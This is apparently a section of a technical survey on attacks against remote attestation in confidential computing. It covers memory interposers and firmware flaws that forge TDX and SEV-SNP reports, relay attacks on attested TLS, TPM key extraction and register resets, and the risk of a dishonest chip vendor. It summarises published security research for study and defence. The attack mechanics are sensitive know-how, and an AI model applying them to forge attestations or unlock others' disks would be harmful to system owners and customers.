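*DDRop*, an attack published in September 2026 by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, drops writes to DDR5 memory. It uses a small board of switches whose parts cost $159 per system, at a quantity of ten and excluding labour. The board takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. The TEE.fail interposer, which extracted keys by recording the memory bus, needed bulky equipment and a slower bus, which made it easier to notice.

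The board introduces an error into a write command. The memory module discards the faulty command and would normally alert the processor, but the board blocks the alert. The old data stays in memory, and the processor later decrypts it as if it were current. The attacker can choose which writes fail and arrange in advance what data will be left behind, but cannot use the board to write new data.

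On TDX, the team used this against page tables, which record where each page of memory is. A hypervisor that controlled these tables could redirect a virtual machine's memory anywhere, so TDX encrypts them and allows only the TDX module to change them. When the hypervisor supplies a page for a new table, the module fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps encrypted data that the attacker left there, which decrypts to entries of the attacker's choice. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this works every time and lets the attacker's own virtual machine map its memory onto any physical address.

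The attacker can then forge a report in three steps:

1. The attacker launches an altered virtual machine. The TDX module measures it correctly and stores the result in the machine's control record.
2. Through the false page table, the machine reaches its own control record and replaces the measurement with that of the approved software.
3. The machine requests a report, and the TDX module returns a valid one containing the false measurement.

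The forgery works in both of Intel's memory modes, the default logical integrity and the stronger cryptographic integrity. Cryptographic integrity uses authentication codes to detect data written under another machine's key, but here the attacker's machine writes to its own record using its own key, so the code is correct.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The researchers could also interfere with virtual machines on SEV-SNP, but they report forging attestation only on TDX.

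The attacker must control the server's software and have physical access once, to install the board. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install the board, or that someone could plant it before the server is delivered. An attacker who only wants to forge reports can install the board in their own server.

### Fabricked and Mior

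Fabricked and Mior forge SEV-SNP reports using software alone. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS. AMD's threat model includes attackers who control both, and a cloud company normally does.

Both attacks take place while SEV-SNP is starting up, when the Secure Processor fills in the Reverse Map Table in main memory. Some of the table's entries protect its own pages from changes. If those entries never reach memory, the hypervisor can edit the table, give itself access to the page that holds a machine's measurement, and replace the measurement with an old copy.

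An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon connected by the Infinity Fabric, which carries data between the cores, memory and devices such as graphics cards. The BIOS sets up part of the routing because the motherboard's maker knows which devices the board has. In Fabricked, an altered BIOS left these settings unlocked. The hypervisor then changed them to send the Secure Processor's writes to a device address instead of the table, and SEV-SNP still started normally.

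Schlüter and colleagues identify two causes. The Secure Processor did not check that the BIOS had locked the routing settings. The fabric also applied its device rules before its memory rules for requests from the Secure Processor, but not for those from the main cores. The researchers could not tell whether the second problem was a hardware bug or intended behaviour.

Fabricked forged an attestation report in every attempt on a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation. The researchers told AMD about the attack in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it became public in April 2026, when AMD released firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

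Mior uses a separate routing flaw. It redirects both the Secure Processor's reads and its writes to a device the attacker controls, according to the researchers' website, *Mior* (2026). The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team used a graphics card because the team believes the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them. The card could return the expected values, so start-up finished without errors while part of the real table stayed empty.

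The team then copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. In a separate test, the team enabled debugging on a protected machine in all 1,000 attempts. Both tests worked even with ciphertext hiding switched on. Mior reads the memory through the Secure Processor's debugging commands.

The researchers tested only one processor model, from the Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but had no setup for changing the BIOS on those chips. AMD lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers further firmware in December. Customers would then have to wait for an update from their server's maker.

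These mistakes were part of a pattern. *RMPocalypse*, a 2025 attack, corrupted the Reverse Map Table with a single write during start-up. *Staleus* (2026) describes a way to make the Secure Processor's view of memory differ from the main cores' view, which could let a malicious hypervisor forge a machine's records. AMD can patch each route to these records, but another route may have the same result while the records remain in ordinary memory with no check that they are current.

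Researchers know less about whether Intel's processors have similar routing flaws. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because it had published much of its code, whereas Intel's checks were proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review by Google's Project Zero security team, which found no way for a malicious BIOS to compromise Intel's TDX but complained about the missing documentation. The lack of a published attack is therefore weak evidence that Intel's checks work well.

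A patch is more useful against attacks that don't steal a key than against key theft. The attacker has no stolen key to keep using after an update, so a verifier can reject vulnerable machines by requiring the fixed firmware version. This depends on the reported version being accurate, and on Milan processors an attacker who has extracted the root secret can forge it.

### Breaking in after a true report

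An attacker may not need to falsify the measurement. After the customer's approved software launches and the chip signs a true report, the host can break into the running machine. Requesting another report will not reveal the break-in.

Fabricked and DDRop can both do this by switching on debugging after the customer has checked the report. The attacker does not have the key to the victim's records, so they overwrite the encrypted flag with other data, which decrypts to effectively random bits. Each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the flag, and the attacker can keep trying. The expected number of attempts is

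$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2.$$

Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts over 1,006 experiments, and the average attack took 1.59 milliseconds. The victim could not detect the failed attempts. De Meulemeester and colleagues restored the original encrypted data after copying the victim's memory, so the victim kept running with an unmodified attestation status. On TDX this works only in the default mode, because the attacker writes to another machine's record with the wrong key, and cryptographic integrity would detect that write.

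Debugging lets the host read and change a machine's memory. SKYFALL, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, lets the host read some of a machine's data but not change it. The attack exploits a shortcut in AMD's L1 data cache, which can hold a piece of data in any of several places. The processor predicts the right place from a short hash of the data's address and checks the full address afterwards. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly use the wrong data, which the attacker can infer from timing.

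The Transient Scheduler Attacks, which AMD disclosed in July 2025, had already exploited this using the virtual addresses that ordinary programs work with. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor computes similar hashes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, so an attacker can also sample data that ordinary programs shouldn't be able to reach.

AMD's earlier fixes left a gap when the hypervisor deliberately causes a virtual machine to fail to start. By then the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it does not clear it as usual. The team used this to recover saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To capture the key, they modified the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not modify the kernel without changing the measurement, but The Hacker News reports that a hypervisor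 could instead run the machine one step at a time until the key appeared. SKYFALL's access to the rest of the machine's memory is very limited. AMD lists microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November.

If an attacker can read but not alter a measured program and its data, the program still runs as written. A customer who sent it confidential data has had that data exposed, but someone who only wanted to know which program ran has still received a correct answer.

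This distinction no longer holds once the attacker reads a key. In the key exchange that Costan and Devadas describe, an attacker who reads the machine's secret $B$ can compute the shared key $g^{AB}$ and send the customer false answers while posing as the machine. An attacker with a disk-encryption key can decrypt the disk and may be able to change its contents, unless the software checks them against a measured hash. The approved program is still in memory, but the customer can no longer rely on what appears to come from it.

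Other software attacks alter the program's execution. *CacheWarp* discards changes in the processor's cache before they reach main memory, so a virtual machine continues with old data. This is a freshness failure like the one in DDRop, but without an interposer. *StackWarp* changes the stack pointer, which tells a program where to find its temporary data and where to continue after finishing a function. The attacker does this from a program running on the same core as the protected machine. The researchers used it to bypass a password check, gain administrator rights and recover a private key. The flaw affected even fully patched Zen 5 processors. Neither attack requires changing the software that the chip measured at launch.

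### A genuine report from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, the customer receives a true report about a secure machine but is talking to a different one. Many services try to prevent this with attested TLS, which ties the attestation report to a connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic.

The attestation report must refer to something in the connection, and choosing what is difficult. Suppose it contains a hash of the server's long-term public key, and an attacker has stolen the matching private key. The attacker can answer the customer's connection, forward the attestation request to the genuine server and return its report. The hash matches the key the customer sees, but the customer is sending data to the attacker.

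Tying the report to the connection's temporary keys prevents that attack as long as those keys stay secret, but it does not show that the customer has reached the intended server. Every machine running the same software has the same measurement, so an attacker who controls the network can carry out a diversion attack, redirecting the customer to a compromised machine whose report also passes.

In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation report to a TLS connection. None prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. According to the article, the flaw arises because the protocol focuses on the software's integrity rather than the server's location.

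The problem affects products in use. SC Media names Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data in TEEs, and Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems. The flaw received a high severity rating in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

SEV-SNP itself has a related weakness. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) built a formal model of that interface, a mathematical description precise enough to prove which attacks are possible. They confirmed most of the critical security properties, including most of those for attestation. However, the messages between a virtual machine and the Secure Processor are not tied to a particular platform, which made several attacks possible in the model.

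Diversion also makes the other attacks more valuable, because the attacker needs to make only one genuine chip sign false reports. A single server with a DDRop board could pose as the approved service to any customer whose connection the attacker can redirect, wherever the real service is running. Binding the report to the connection would not help, because the connection does end at the machine that produced the report. The customer would need to know which physical machines to expect and reject reports from all others.

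The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on attested connections, SEAT, is including formal verification in its standards work. This should help its members find relay attacks before products adopt a protocol. Formal verification cannot make the hardware trustworthy, and SC Media reports that researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, still question whether confidential computing can give customers real independence from foreign suppliers.

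| Attack | What the attacker needs | Which condition fails | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Brief access to memory modules | Honest measurement and isolation | Firmware checks at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Honest measurement on SEV-SNP; isolation on SGX | None planned by AMD |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Honest measurement and isolation | Firmware, April 2026 |
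| DDRop (September 2026) | An interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the server's software | Honest measurement on TDX; isolation in the default mode | No update adds freshness to existing memory encryption |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | Honest measurement and isolation | SEV firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
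| SKYFALL (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Isolation, for reading only | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| Relay and diversion on attested TLS (2026) | Control of the connection and a malicious or compromised machine | The report comes from the machine the customer meant to reach | None of the seven bindings tested; standards work continues |

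## Have TPMs protected their keys any better?

Many attacks on TEEs succeed because an attestation key or a measurement passes through main memory. A TPM on its own chip keeps both out of main memory and runs no outside programs that could observe them. Even so, researchers have recovered private keys from several TPMs, including a model certified as resistant to the attack they used. They have also made intact TPMs attest to software that never ran, which is easier than stealing a key.

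### How a TPM records a boot

A TPM stores measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only extend them, by the rule that TDX later adopted:

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $m$ is the new measurement. If a register starts at zero and the computer loads two programs with measurements $m_1$ and $m_2$, the register ends up holding $H(H(0 \,\|\, m_1) \,\|\, m_2)$. Only a reset of the TPM sets the register back to zero.

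To attest, the TPM signs its register values together with the verifier's nonce. The computer also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the hashes to check that the log produces the signed values, then compares each entry with its list of approved software.

The TPM's maker installs an endorsement key, which identifies the chip. A certificate authority relies on this key when certifying the attestation key that signs the reports.

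A TPM can also seal a secret, such as a disk-encryption key, and release it only when the registers hold certain values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, works this way by default and doesn't ask for a PIN. Researchers often test TPM attacks on BitLocker because unlocking the disk proves the attack worked.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

TPMs come in three forms, which keep their keys in different places:

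| Form | What it is | Where the keys are | Who is best placed to reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A separate chip on the motherboard | In the chip's own memory | Someone who can open the chip or exploit a flaw in it |
| Firmware | A program on a security coprocessor, such as the AMD Secure Processor or Intel's Management Engine | Encrypted on the motherboard's flash chip, under keys unique to the processor | Someone who can take over the coprocessor |
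| Virtual | Software that a hypervisor provides to a virtual machine | In the host's software, sometimes with a hardware TPM behind it | The cloud company |

A virtual TPM protects its keys from an intruder in the customer's operating system but not from whoever runs the hypervisor. Its signature is therefore only as trustworthy as the cloud company that runs the hypervisor, unless a TEE protects the virtual TPM.

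### Opening the chip

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a chip-security engineer, broke into a discrete TPM made by Infineon. His *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010) describes removing a chip's outer layers and mapping its wiring under a microscope. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* reports that he dissolved the casing with acid and used tiny needles to intercept the chip's instructions. These were unencrypted because he was tapping the chip's internal wires. LinuxSecurity also reports that he could read stored data, including cryptographic keys.

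Tarnovsky's attack took six months and an electron microscope that cost about $70,000. Dark Reading's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* gives a rental price of $350 an hour and reports that he used up many chips. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, called the attack "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment", according to Help Net Security's *Researcher hacks security encryption chip found on millions of PCs*.

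That is reassuring for the owner of a stolen laptop, because a thief would have to repeat the work on the laptop's own chip and might destroy it. A verifier has more reason to worry, because a forger can buy several computers, ruin most of their TPMs and still extract one certified key.

### ROCA

In 2017, researchers found that Infineon's chips had been generating weak RSA keys, a flaw now called ROCA. RSA is a signature and encryption scheme whose public key contains a number $N = pq$, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor $N$ can compute the private key, so an attacker could break a weak key using only the public key, without access to the computer.

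To generate keys faster, Infineon's library built each prime from a formula. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked it out from the statistics of a large number of keys, without seeing the code:

$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

Here $M$ is a fixed number, the product of the first several dozen primes. Only $k$ and $a$ are random. For a 512-bit key, each prime should have nearly 256 bits of randomness, but $k$ supplies 37 bits and $a$ supplies 62, for a total of 99.

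There are still far too many combinations to try one by one, but Coppersmith's algorithm can recover a prime from about half the information in it. Knowing $p \bmod M$ would give more than half, so the researchers replaced $M$ with a smaller number that divides it, which left far fewer values of $a$ to guess. They ran the algorithm for each guess, and it produced the prime when the guess was right.

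TPMs mostly used 2048-bit keys. Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring one would take at most 141 years on a single processor core, or about $40,000 of rented computing, and on average half that time and money. The work can easily be split across cores, so a thousand of them would need at most about seven weeks. The team factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits. To check their estimates for 2048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on an affected smartcard and used the 24 that needed the least work to factor.

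Of 41 laptop models sampled, 10 had TPMs that produced vulnerable keys. An attacker who factors an attestation key can forge reports. One who factors an endorsement key can create new keys outside the TPM that a remote system will trust.

The formula also leaves a pattern in $N$ that a program can detect in microseconds, so a verifier can reject weak keys without knowing whether anyone has factored them. The CRoCS research group's website, *ROCA*, lists updates or guidance from Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu. However, according to Nemec and colleagues, nobody can change the endorsement key that the maker installs, even if it is weak.

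### TPM-Fail

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) measured how long TPMs took to produce ECDSA signatures, each of which uses a secret random number $k$. Intel's firmware TPM skipped leading zeros in $k$ four bits at a time, so a faster signature revealed a smaller $k$. A chip from STMicroelectronics skipped them one bit at a time. Like the CacheQuote attack on SGX, TPM-Fail recovered a key by combining tiny leaks from many signatures.

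Measuring the difference was easy because TPMs are slow. An ECDSA signature took Intel's about 130 milliseconds, in which the main processor completed hundreds of millions of cycles. The attack on Intel's TPM needed 78 signatures in which $k$ began with four zeros. These occur once in 16, which gives the first total in this table:

| TPM | Attacker | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
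| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Another computer on the network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

In the network attack, a virtual private network (VPN) server identified itself with an attestation key in its TPM. The attacker repeatedly opened connections, timed the replies and recovered the key without logging in to the server. Both computers were on the same local network, where timing is more precise than over the internet. Moghimi and colleagues also found the leak in signatures made by the TPM's own attestation command, using a second signature scheme.

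Intel had been using an outdated version of its own cryptography library. It released new firmware in November 2019, nine months after the report. STMicroelectronics supplied an updated chip, which withstood the attack. After an update, the TPM can generate a new attestation key to replace one that may have leaked.

### faulTPM

The voltage glitching that extracted root secrets from AMD's server processors also works on its desktop and laptop chips, where the Secure Processor runs the firmware TPM. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used it to run their own code on the Secure Processor and obtain a value derived from a secret unique to the chip. They used this value to calculate the keys protecting the TPM's stored data, copied that data from the flash chip and decrypted it.

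This exposed everything the TPM had stored, regardless of PINs or register values. The equipment cost about $195, and an attack on an unfamiliar computer took two to three hours. After that, the attacker could return and read the TPM's current data in about 15 minutes, because the chip's secret never changes. An attacker could also do the glitching before the computer reached its buyer.

Jacob and colleagues tested three computers with AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. They used the extracted data to decrypt a BitLocker disk. They did not forge an attestation report, but an attacker with the TPM's keys could sign any register values. They concluded that AMD could not fix existing chips. Intel had added circuits that detect such faults to its equivalent coprocessor.

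### Flaws in shared code

The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code that manufacturers use in their own TPMs, so one mistake in it can affect several products. In August 2026 the group disclosed two flaws in every revision of the code up to the 2025 one. The flaws could let an attacker get a certificate for a false attestation key without extracting any key from the TPM.

Before certifying an attestation key, a certificate authority can send a challenge encrypted to the TPM's endorsement key. A genuine TPM decrypts the challenge only if it also holds the attestation key. An attacker who can decrypt the challenge by other means can obtain a certificate for a key held outside the TPM and use that key to sign anything.

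The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) traces the first flaw to poor separation between stored keys and unfinished hash calculations, which lets an attacker falsify attestations and credentials. The second flaw is a timing leak that, according to the group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026), could let an attacker decrypt data meant for the endorsement key, including these challenges.

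Exploiting either flaw requires privileged access to the TPM, according to *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), an advisory from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. That requirement keeps out most remote intruders, but the computer's owner already has such access.

AMD confirmed that the flaws affect its firmware TPMs. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) lists Ryzen 3000 to 9000 series desktop processors among those affected and reports that fixes for most models had been available since May. An earlier flaw in the reference code, from 2025, could let an attacker read data stored in the TPM, according to AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*.

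### Resetting the registers

An attacker can also leave the keys alone and falsify the registers. The TPM's record is reliable only if the TPM and the rest of the computer always reset together. With a discrete TPM, this depends on the motherboard's wiring. In 2004, security researcher Bernhard Kauer discovered that an early TPM could be reset separately. He concluded that this broke remote attestation because an attacker could reproduce any register value.

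Current TPMs still have this weakness. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) tested a laptop and a desktop with Infineon TPM 2.0 chips. They started their own operating system and reset only the TPM, which set its registers to zero. They then sent it the measurements of a normal Windows boot, which are not secret because the computer logs most of them and the rest can be worked out. The registers ended up with the same values that Windows would have produced, so the TPM released the disk key.

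Each attack took less than ten minutes and needed only jumper cables costing at most $5. The team did not test remote attestation, but an attestation report covers the same registers, so the TPM would use its real key to sign the false values along with the verifier's fresh nonce.

The usual defences do not prevent this. Encrypting the connection between processor and TPM stops eavesdropping, but the attacker's operating system can set up its own valid encrypted session. Hiding the log would slow the attacker down, but verifiers need it to interpret the registers. A PIN stops a thief from unlocking the disk, but it does not help a remote verifier when the attacker owns the computer and knows the PIN.

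Some motherboards may tie the two resets together more securely. Other attacks need no wires. In 2018, Han and colleagues found ways to reset and forge the registers through flaws in how computers handle power management, and in 2024 a group called Hacky Solutions reset discrete TPMs using only software.

### Listening to the bus

A discrete TPM communicates with the processor over exposed wires on the motherboard. When it releases a disk key, the key may cross these wires unencrypted. *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) reports that one researcher captured a BitLocker key in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware.

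This attack cannot forge an attestation, because the attestation key stays inside the TPM and only its signatures cross the bus. An attacker who alters the traffic is more dangerous to a verifier, because the TPM also receives measurements over the bus. Jacob and colleagues cite work by Winter and Dietrich, who used active attacks on the bus to bypass the TPM's protections, including its chain of boot measurements.

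Firmware TPMs have no such wires to tap, so Werling, Zahin and Seifert recommend building TPMs into the processor or chipset. *faulTPM*, which Werling and Seifert co-wrote two years earlier, preferred discrete TPMs for private keys that should never leave the chip, on the grounds that nobody was known to have extracted a discrete TPM's complete contents. Tarnovsky's work makes that claim doubtful, but his attack was far more expensive than the one in *faulTPM*.

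Remote attestation requires both a secret key and registers that hold accurate measurements. Discrete TPMs have protected the key better against physical attack, while firmware TPMs have protected the registers better. Neither type is therefore enough for a verifier who distrusts the machine's owner.

### Restoring an old copy of the TPM's memory

An attacker can also put an old copy of a firmware TPM's encrypted data back on the flash chip. That data includes the count of wrong PINs. By default, Windows sets the TPM to lock after 32 failures and then allow one more attempt every ten minutes, but an attacker who restores an old copy before the TPM locks can keep guessing.

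To prevent this, newer flash chips contain counters that only go up. The processor increases the counter when it saves new data, so it can recognise an older copy. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein et al., 2026) describes two ways around this. AMD's processors did not check that the counter had gone up, so an interposer could block the change unnoticed. When the researchers disturbed the supply voltage of flash chips from Winbond, a leading manufacturer, the chips leaked the key that authenticates the counter. Two AMD desktops without these counters accepted an old copy with no further tampering.

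On an AMD laptop, the attack cut the time to try every four-digit PIN for Windows Hello, the Windows login system, from 69 days to 40 hours. On an Intel laptop, it cut the time to try every six-digit BitLocker PIN from 19 years to 20 days. It did not reveal the TPM's attestation key. The manufacturers had not committed to fixing the underlying flaws, though Microsoft said it would recommend Hello PINs of at least six digits.

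### What a TPM offers compared with a TEE

An attestation key in a discrete TPM is out of reach of attacks such as Foreshadow, which reads the processor's cache, and TEE.fail, which records traffic to main memory. The TPM also handles only a limited set of commands and, unlike a TEE, does not have to run customers' programs beside an attacker's.

But a TPM protects only itself and does not isolate running code, so anyone with administrator rights can read or change the programs whose measurements it has signed. It also signs whatever hashes the firmware reports, even false ones, so its TCB is much larger than a TEE's.

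A second signature from a TPM gives extra assurance only if the TPM is independent of the TEE. AMD's firmware TPM runs on the same Secure Processor design that signs SEV-SNP reports, so an attacker who takes over that processor could undermine both the TPM and the reports. A discrete chip from another company avoids this overlap, and some proposals use one to tie a TEE to a known data centre.

### What certification caught and missed

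Many discrete TPMs are certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an independent laboratory checks a product against a list of threats. A number from 1 to 7 shows how thorough the evaluation was. Many TPMs are also approved under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products.

The testers foresaw physical attacks like Tarnovsky's. Infineon said independent tests had found that the attack required too much skill to affect many users, according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Hardware TPM Hacked*. Tarnovsky's attack took six months and an expensive microscope, which supports that finding. However, he says Infineon first told him the attack was impossible.

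Certification failed to catch ROCA. The library had been producing weak keys since at least 2012, yet it was in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and at level 5+ of Common Criteria. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied it only in compiled form, even for certification. They also criticise the scheme for giving products credit when their designs are hard for attackers to obtain. Such secrecy also delays outside researchers, who found the flaw.

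The failure to catch TPM-Fail is harder to excuse, because the STMicroelectronics chip was certified at level 4+ against a list of threats that included timing attacks. Moghimi and colleagues called this the second time, after ROCA, that Common Criteria had failed to deliver the expected security, and argued for continual re-evaluation as attacks improve. Of the three discrete chips they tested, only Nuvoton's took the same time for every ECDSA signature. Infineon's signing time varied, but they found no way to exploit the variation.

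A certificate for the chip would not catch the reset attack either, because a TPM is supposed to clear its registers when it resets. The fault is in the motherboard, which lets someone reset the TPM while the computer keeps running.

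## What if the chip vendor is dishonest or coerced?

Every certificate chain in remote attestation ends at a key that the chip vendor holds. The vendor could therefore forge a report far more easily than the outside attackers described so far, who had to defeat its design. It could create an attestation key on an ordinary computer and certify that the key belongs to a chip. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with trust in one. Customers must believe that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, that its firmware has no exploitable flaws, that it keeps its root keys safe and that its server hands out authentic certificates.

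### Certifying a chip that does not exist

Let $V$ be the vendor's signing key. The vendor generates a private key $x$ with public half $X$, invents a chip identifier $i$, chooses the firmware versions $v$ that the imaginary chip should appear to have, and signs a certificate:

$$\text{Sign}_V(X,\; i,\; v)$$

It can then use $x$ to sign a report containing any measurement and the verifier's fresh nonce. The verifier checks the certificate with the vendor's public key and the report with $X$, and both checks pass. The vendor would produce a real chip's certificate in the same way, so the verifier can't tell from the certificate that there is no chip.

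AMD's system gives outsiders little else to examine. On its Turin processors, the identifier is an 8-byte random number, so an invented identifier looks the same as a real one. AMD keeps no copy of the certificates in the system that issues them, and gives every chip's certificate the serial number zero. According to the IETF wiki page *AMD Key Distribution Service*, the service has no method for listing what it holds. So outsiders can't count the certificates and compare the total with the number of chips sold.

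A false certificate is useful only to someone who can also direct the victim to the false machine, such as a cloud company or an agency that controls the network. The victim's best protection is to know in advance which keys to expect. In 2011, an intruder used DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites' keys, to issue a false certificate for Google. The certificate's signature was valid, but Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites and warned a user in Iran. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel or AMD chip has no such list, so it can't detect a false certificate this way.

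### What the vendors know about each chip

Even a list of expected chips fails if the vendor can sign as one of them. That depends on which of a chip's secrets the vendor knows:

| Secret | Who generates it | What the vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's provisioning secret | Intel's key generation facility | A copy |
| Intel's sealing secret | The chip or Intel's factory (accounts differ) | Nothing, according to Intel |
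| Shared keys of an Intel server with several processors | The processors | An encrypted copy, or nothing, depending on how the owner registers the server |
| AMD's root secret for a chip's VCEKs | Not documented | Probably a copy |
| AMD's seed for a cloud company's attestation keys | AMD's documents imply AMD | Probably the seed |

Costan and Devadas, who pieced together Intel's process from public documents, report that Intel stores the provisioning secret in a database to recognise the chip later. Because the chip's provisioning certification key (PCK) comes from this secret, as Sharemind notes, Intel could calculate the PCK of a real chip and use it to certify false attestation keys. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes a similar facility for the secrets of Intel's management engine, another component. The researchers think it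 is probably a secure server connected to the equipment that programs chips at the factory.

Accounts differ on whether Intel ever holds the sealing secret. Costan and Devadas conclude that the chip generates it internally, which would mean Intel never had it. Intel states in a support article that it removes all traces of the secret from its systems after burning it into the chip, and its support staff have repeated this on the company's forum. That implies Intel's systems hold the secret for a time, so customers must rely on a deletion they cannot check. However, the provisioning key is calculated without this secret, so even a perfect deletion would not stop Intel from forging a remote attestation report.

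Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* explains that in servers with several processors, the processors instead generate random keys and share them. To get a certificate, the server encrypts these keys and sends them to Intel, whose registration service uses them to calculate the public half of the PCK. An owner who registers directly gives Intel permission to store the encrypted keys. With indirect registration, Intel says it uses them only long enough to produce the certificate. A "Cached Keys" flag in the certificate records which method applies, and Intel can't reverse it for that set of keys. A verifier can insist on indirect registration but must still trust Intel, which sets the flag and receives the keys either way.

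AMD's documents do not state whether it keeps each chip's root secret, but its certificate service suggests that it does. AMD's server can certify a chip's VCEK for a new combination of firmware versions without contacting the chip. A request for a Milan chip contains three version numbers from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, which allows

$$128^3 \times 256 = 2^{29}$$

combinations, or about 537 million keys for each chip. AMD could in theory have recorded every public key at the factory, but it is far more likely to calculate them from a stored secret. It could calculate the private keys from the same secret.

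AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud company and product line. AMD issues keys derived from that seed at the company's request, and the certificate names the company instead of a chip. A false report signed with one of these keys would not need a false chip certificate.

### Theft of the vendor's signing keys

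A thief with the vendor's signing key could issue the same false certificates, and outsiders would again see only valid signatures. The vendor might notice an intrusion. It might also recognise a false certificate whose identifier matches no chip in its manufacturing records, but only if someone sent it the certificate, since verifiers check certificates on their own computers.

How well the keys resist theft depends partly on whether the systems holding them are connected to a network. AMD's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization API* (2020) places both the root and intermediate private keys in its Key Distribution Server. AMD's later documents describe this server as a system built around hardware security modules, which use keys without releasing them. An open-source project's documentation on Docs.rs describes the root key as offline and the intermediate key as online. Both descriptions could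 be correct if part of AMD's system is offline.

Theft of Milan's root key would affect only Milan chips. AMD could create another key, certify the same chips again and ask verifiers to replace their stored copies of the root certificate. A verifier that missed the announcement could keep accepting forgeries for years, because the root certificate lasts 25 years. If the thief had also copied the chips' root secrets, the only remedy would be new chips, because new certificates for the old ones would cover keys that the thief could calculate.

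### Concealing a known compromise

A vendor can also mislead verifiers by not disclosing a flaw it knows about. Brief secrecy is normal, because researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a patch before they publish. AMD knew about MilanLaunchy for four months before publication, and Intel knew about ÆPIC Leak for eight. The delay avoids giving attackers the details, but in the meantime verifiers go on trusting reports that the vendor knows someone could forge.

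A disclosure can also be too vague to be much use. After AMD's 2021 bulletin on Milan's decryption flaw, Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the firmware to learn that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. They also found no public documentation of how AMD protects the root secret. A customer who read the bulletin in 2021 could not have worked out that the flaw would later help expose that secret.

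If a vendor conceals a flaw, it is most likely to come to light because outside researchers find it independently. Two groups found Foreshadow independently, so a vendor can't count on being the only one to know about a flaw. Researchers are much less likely to discover that someone has copied a vendor's database of secrets, because the theft changes nothing in the chips they can test.

### A weakness built into the silicon

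A vendor could build in a weakness on purpose and call it a mistake if anyone found it. There is no evidence that AMD deliberately left out Milan's write protection for fuses, but a deliberate omission would have looked the same.

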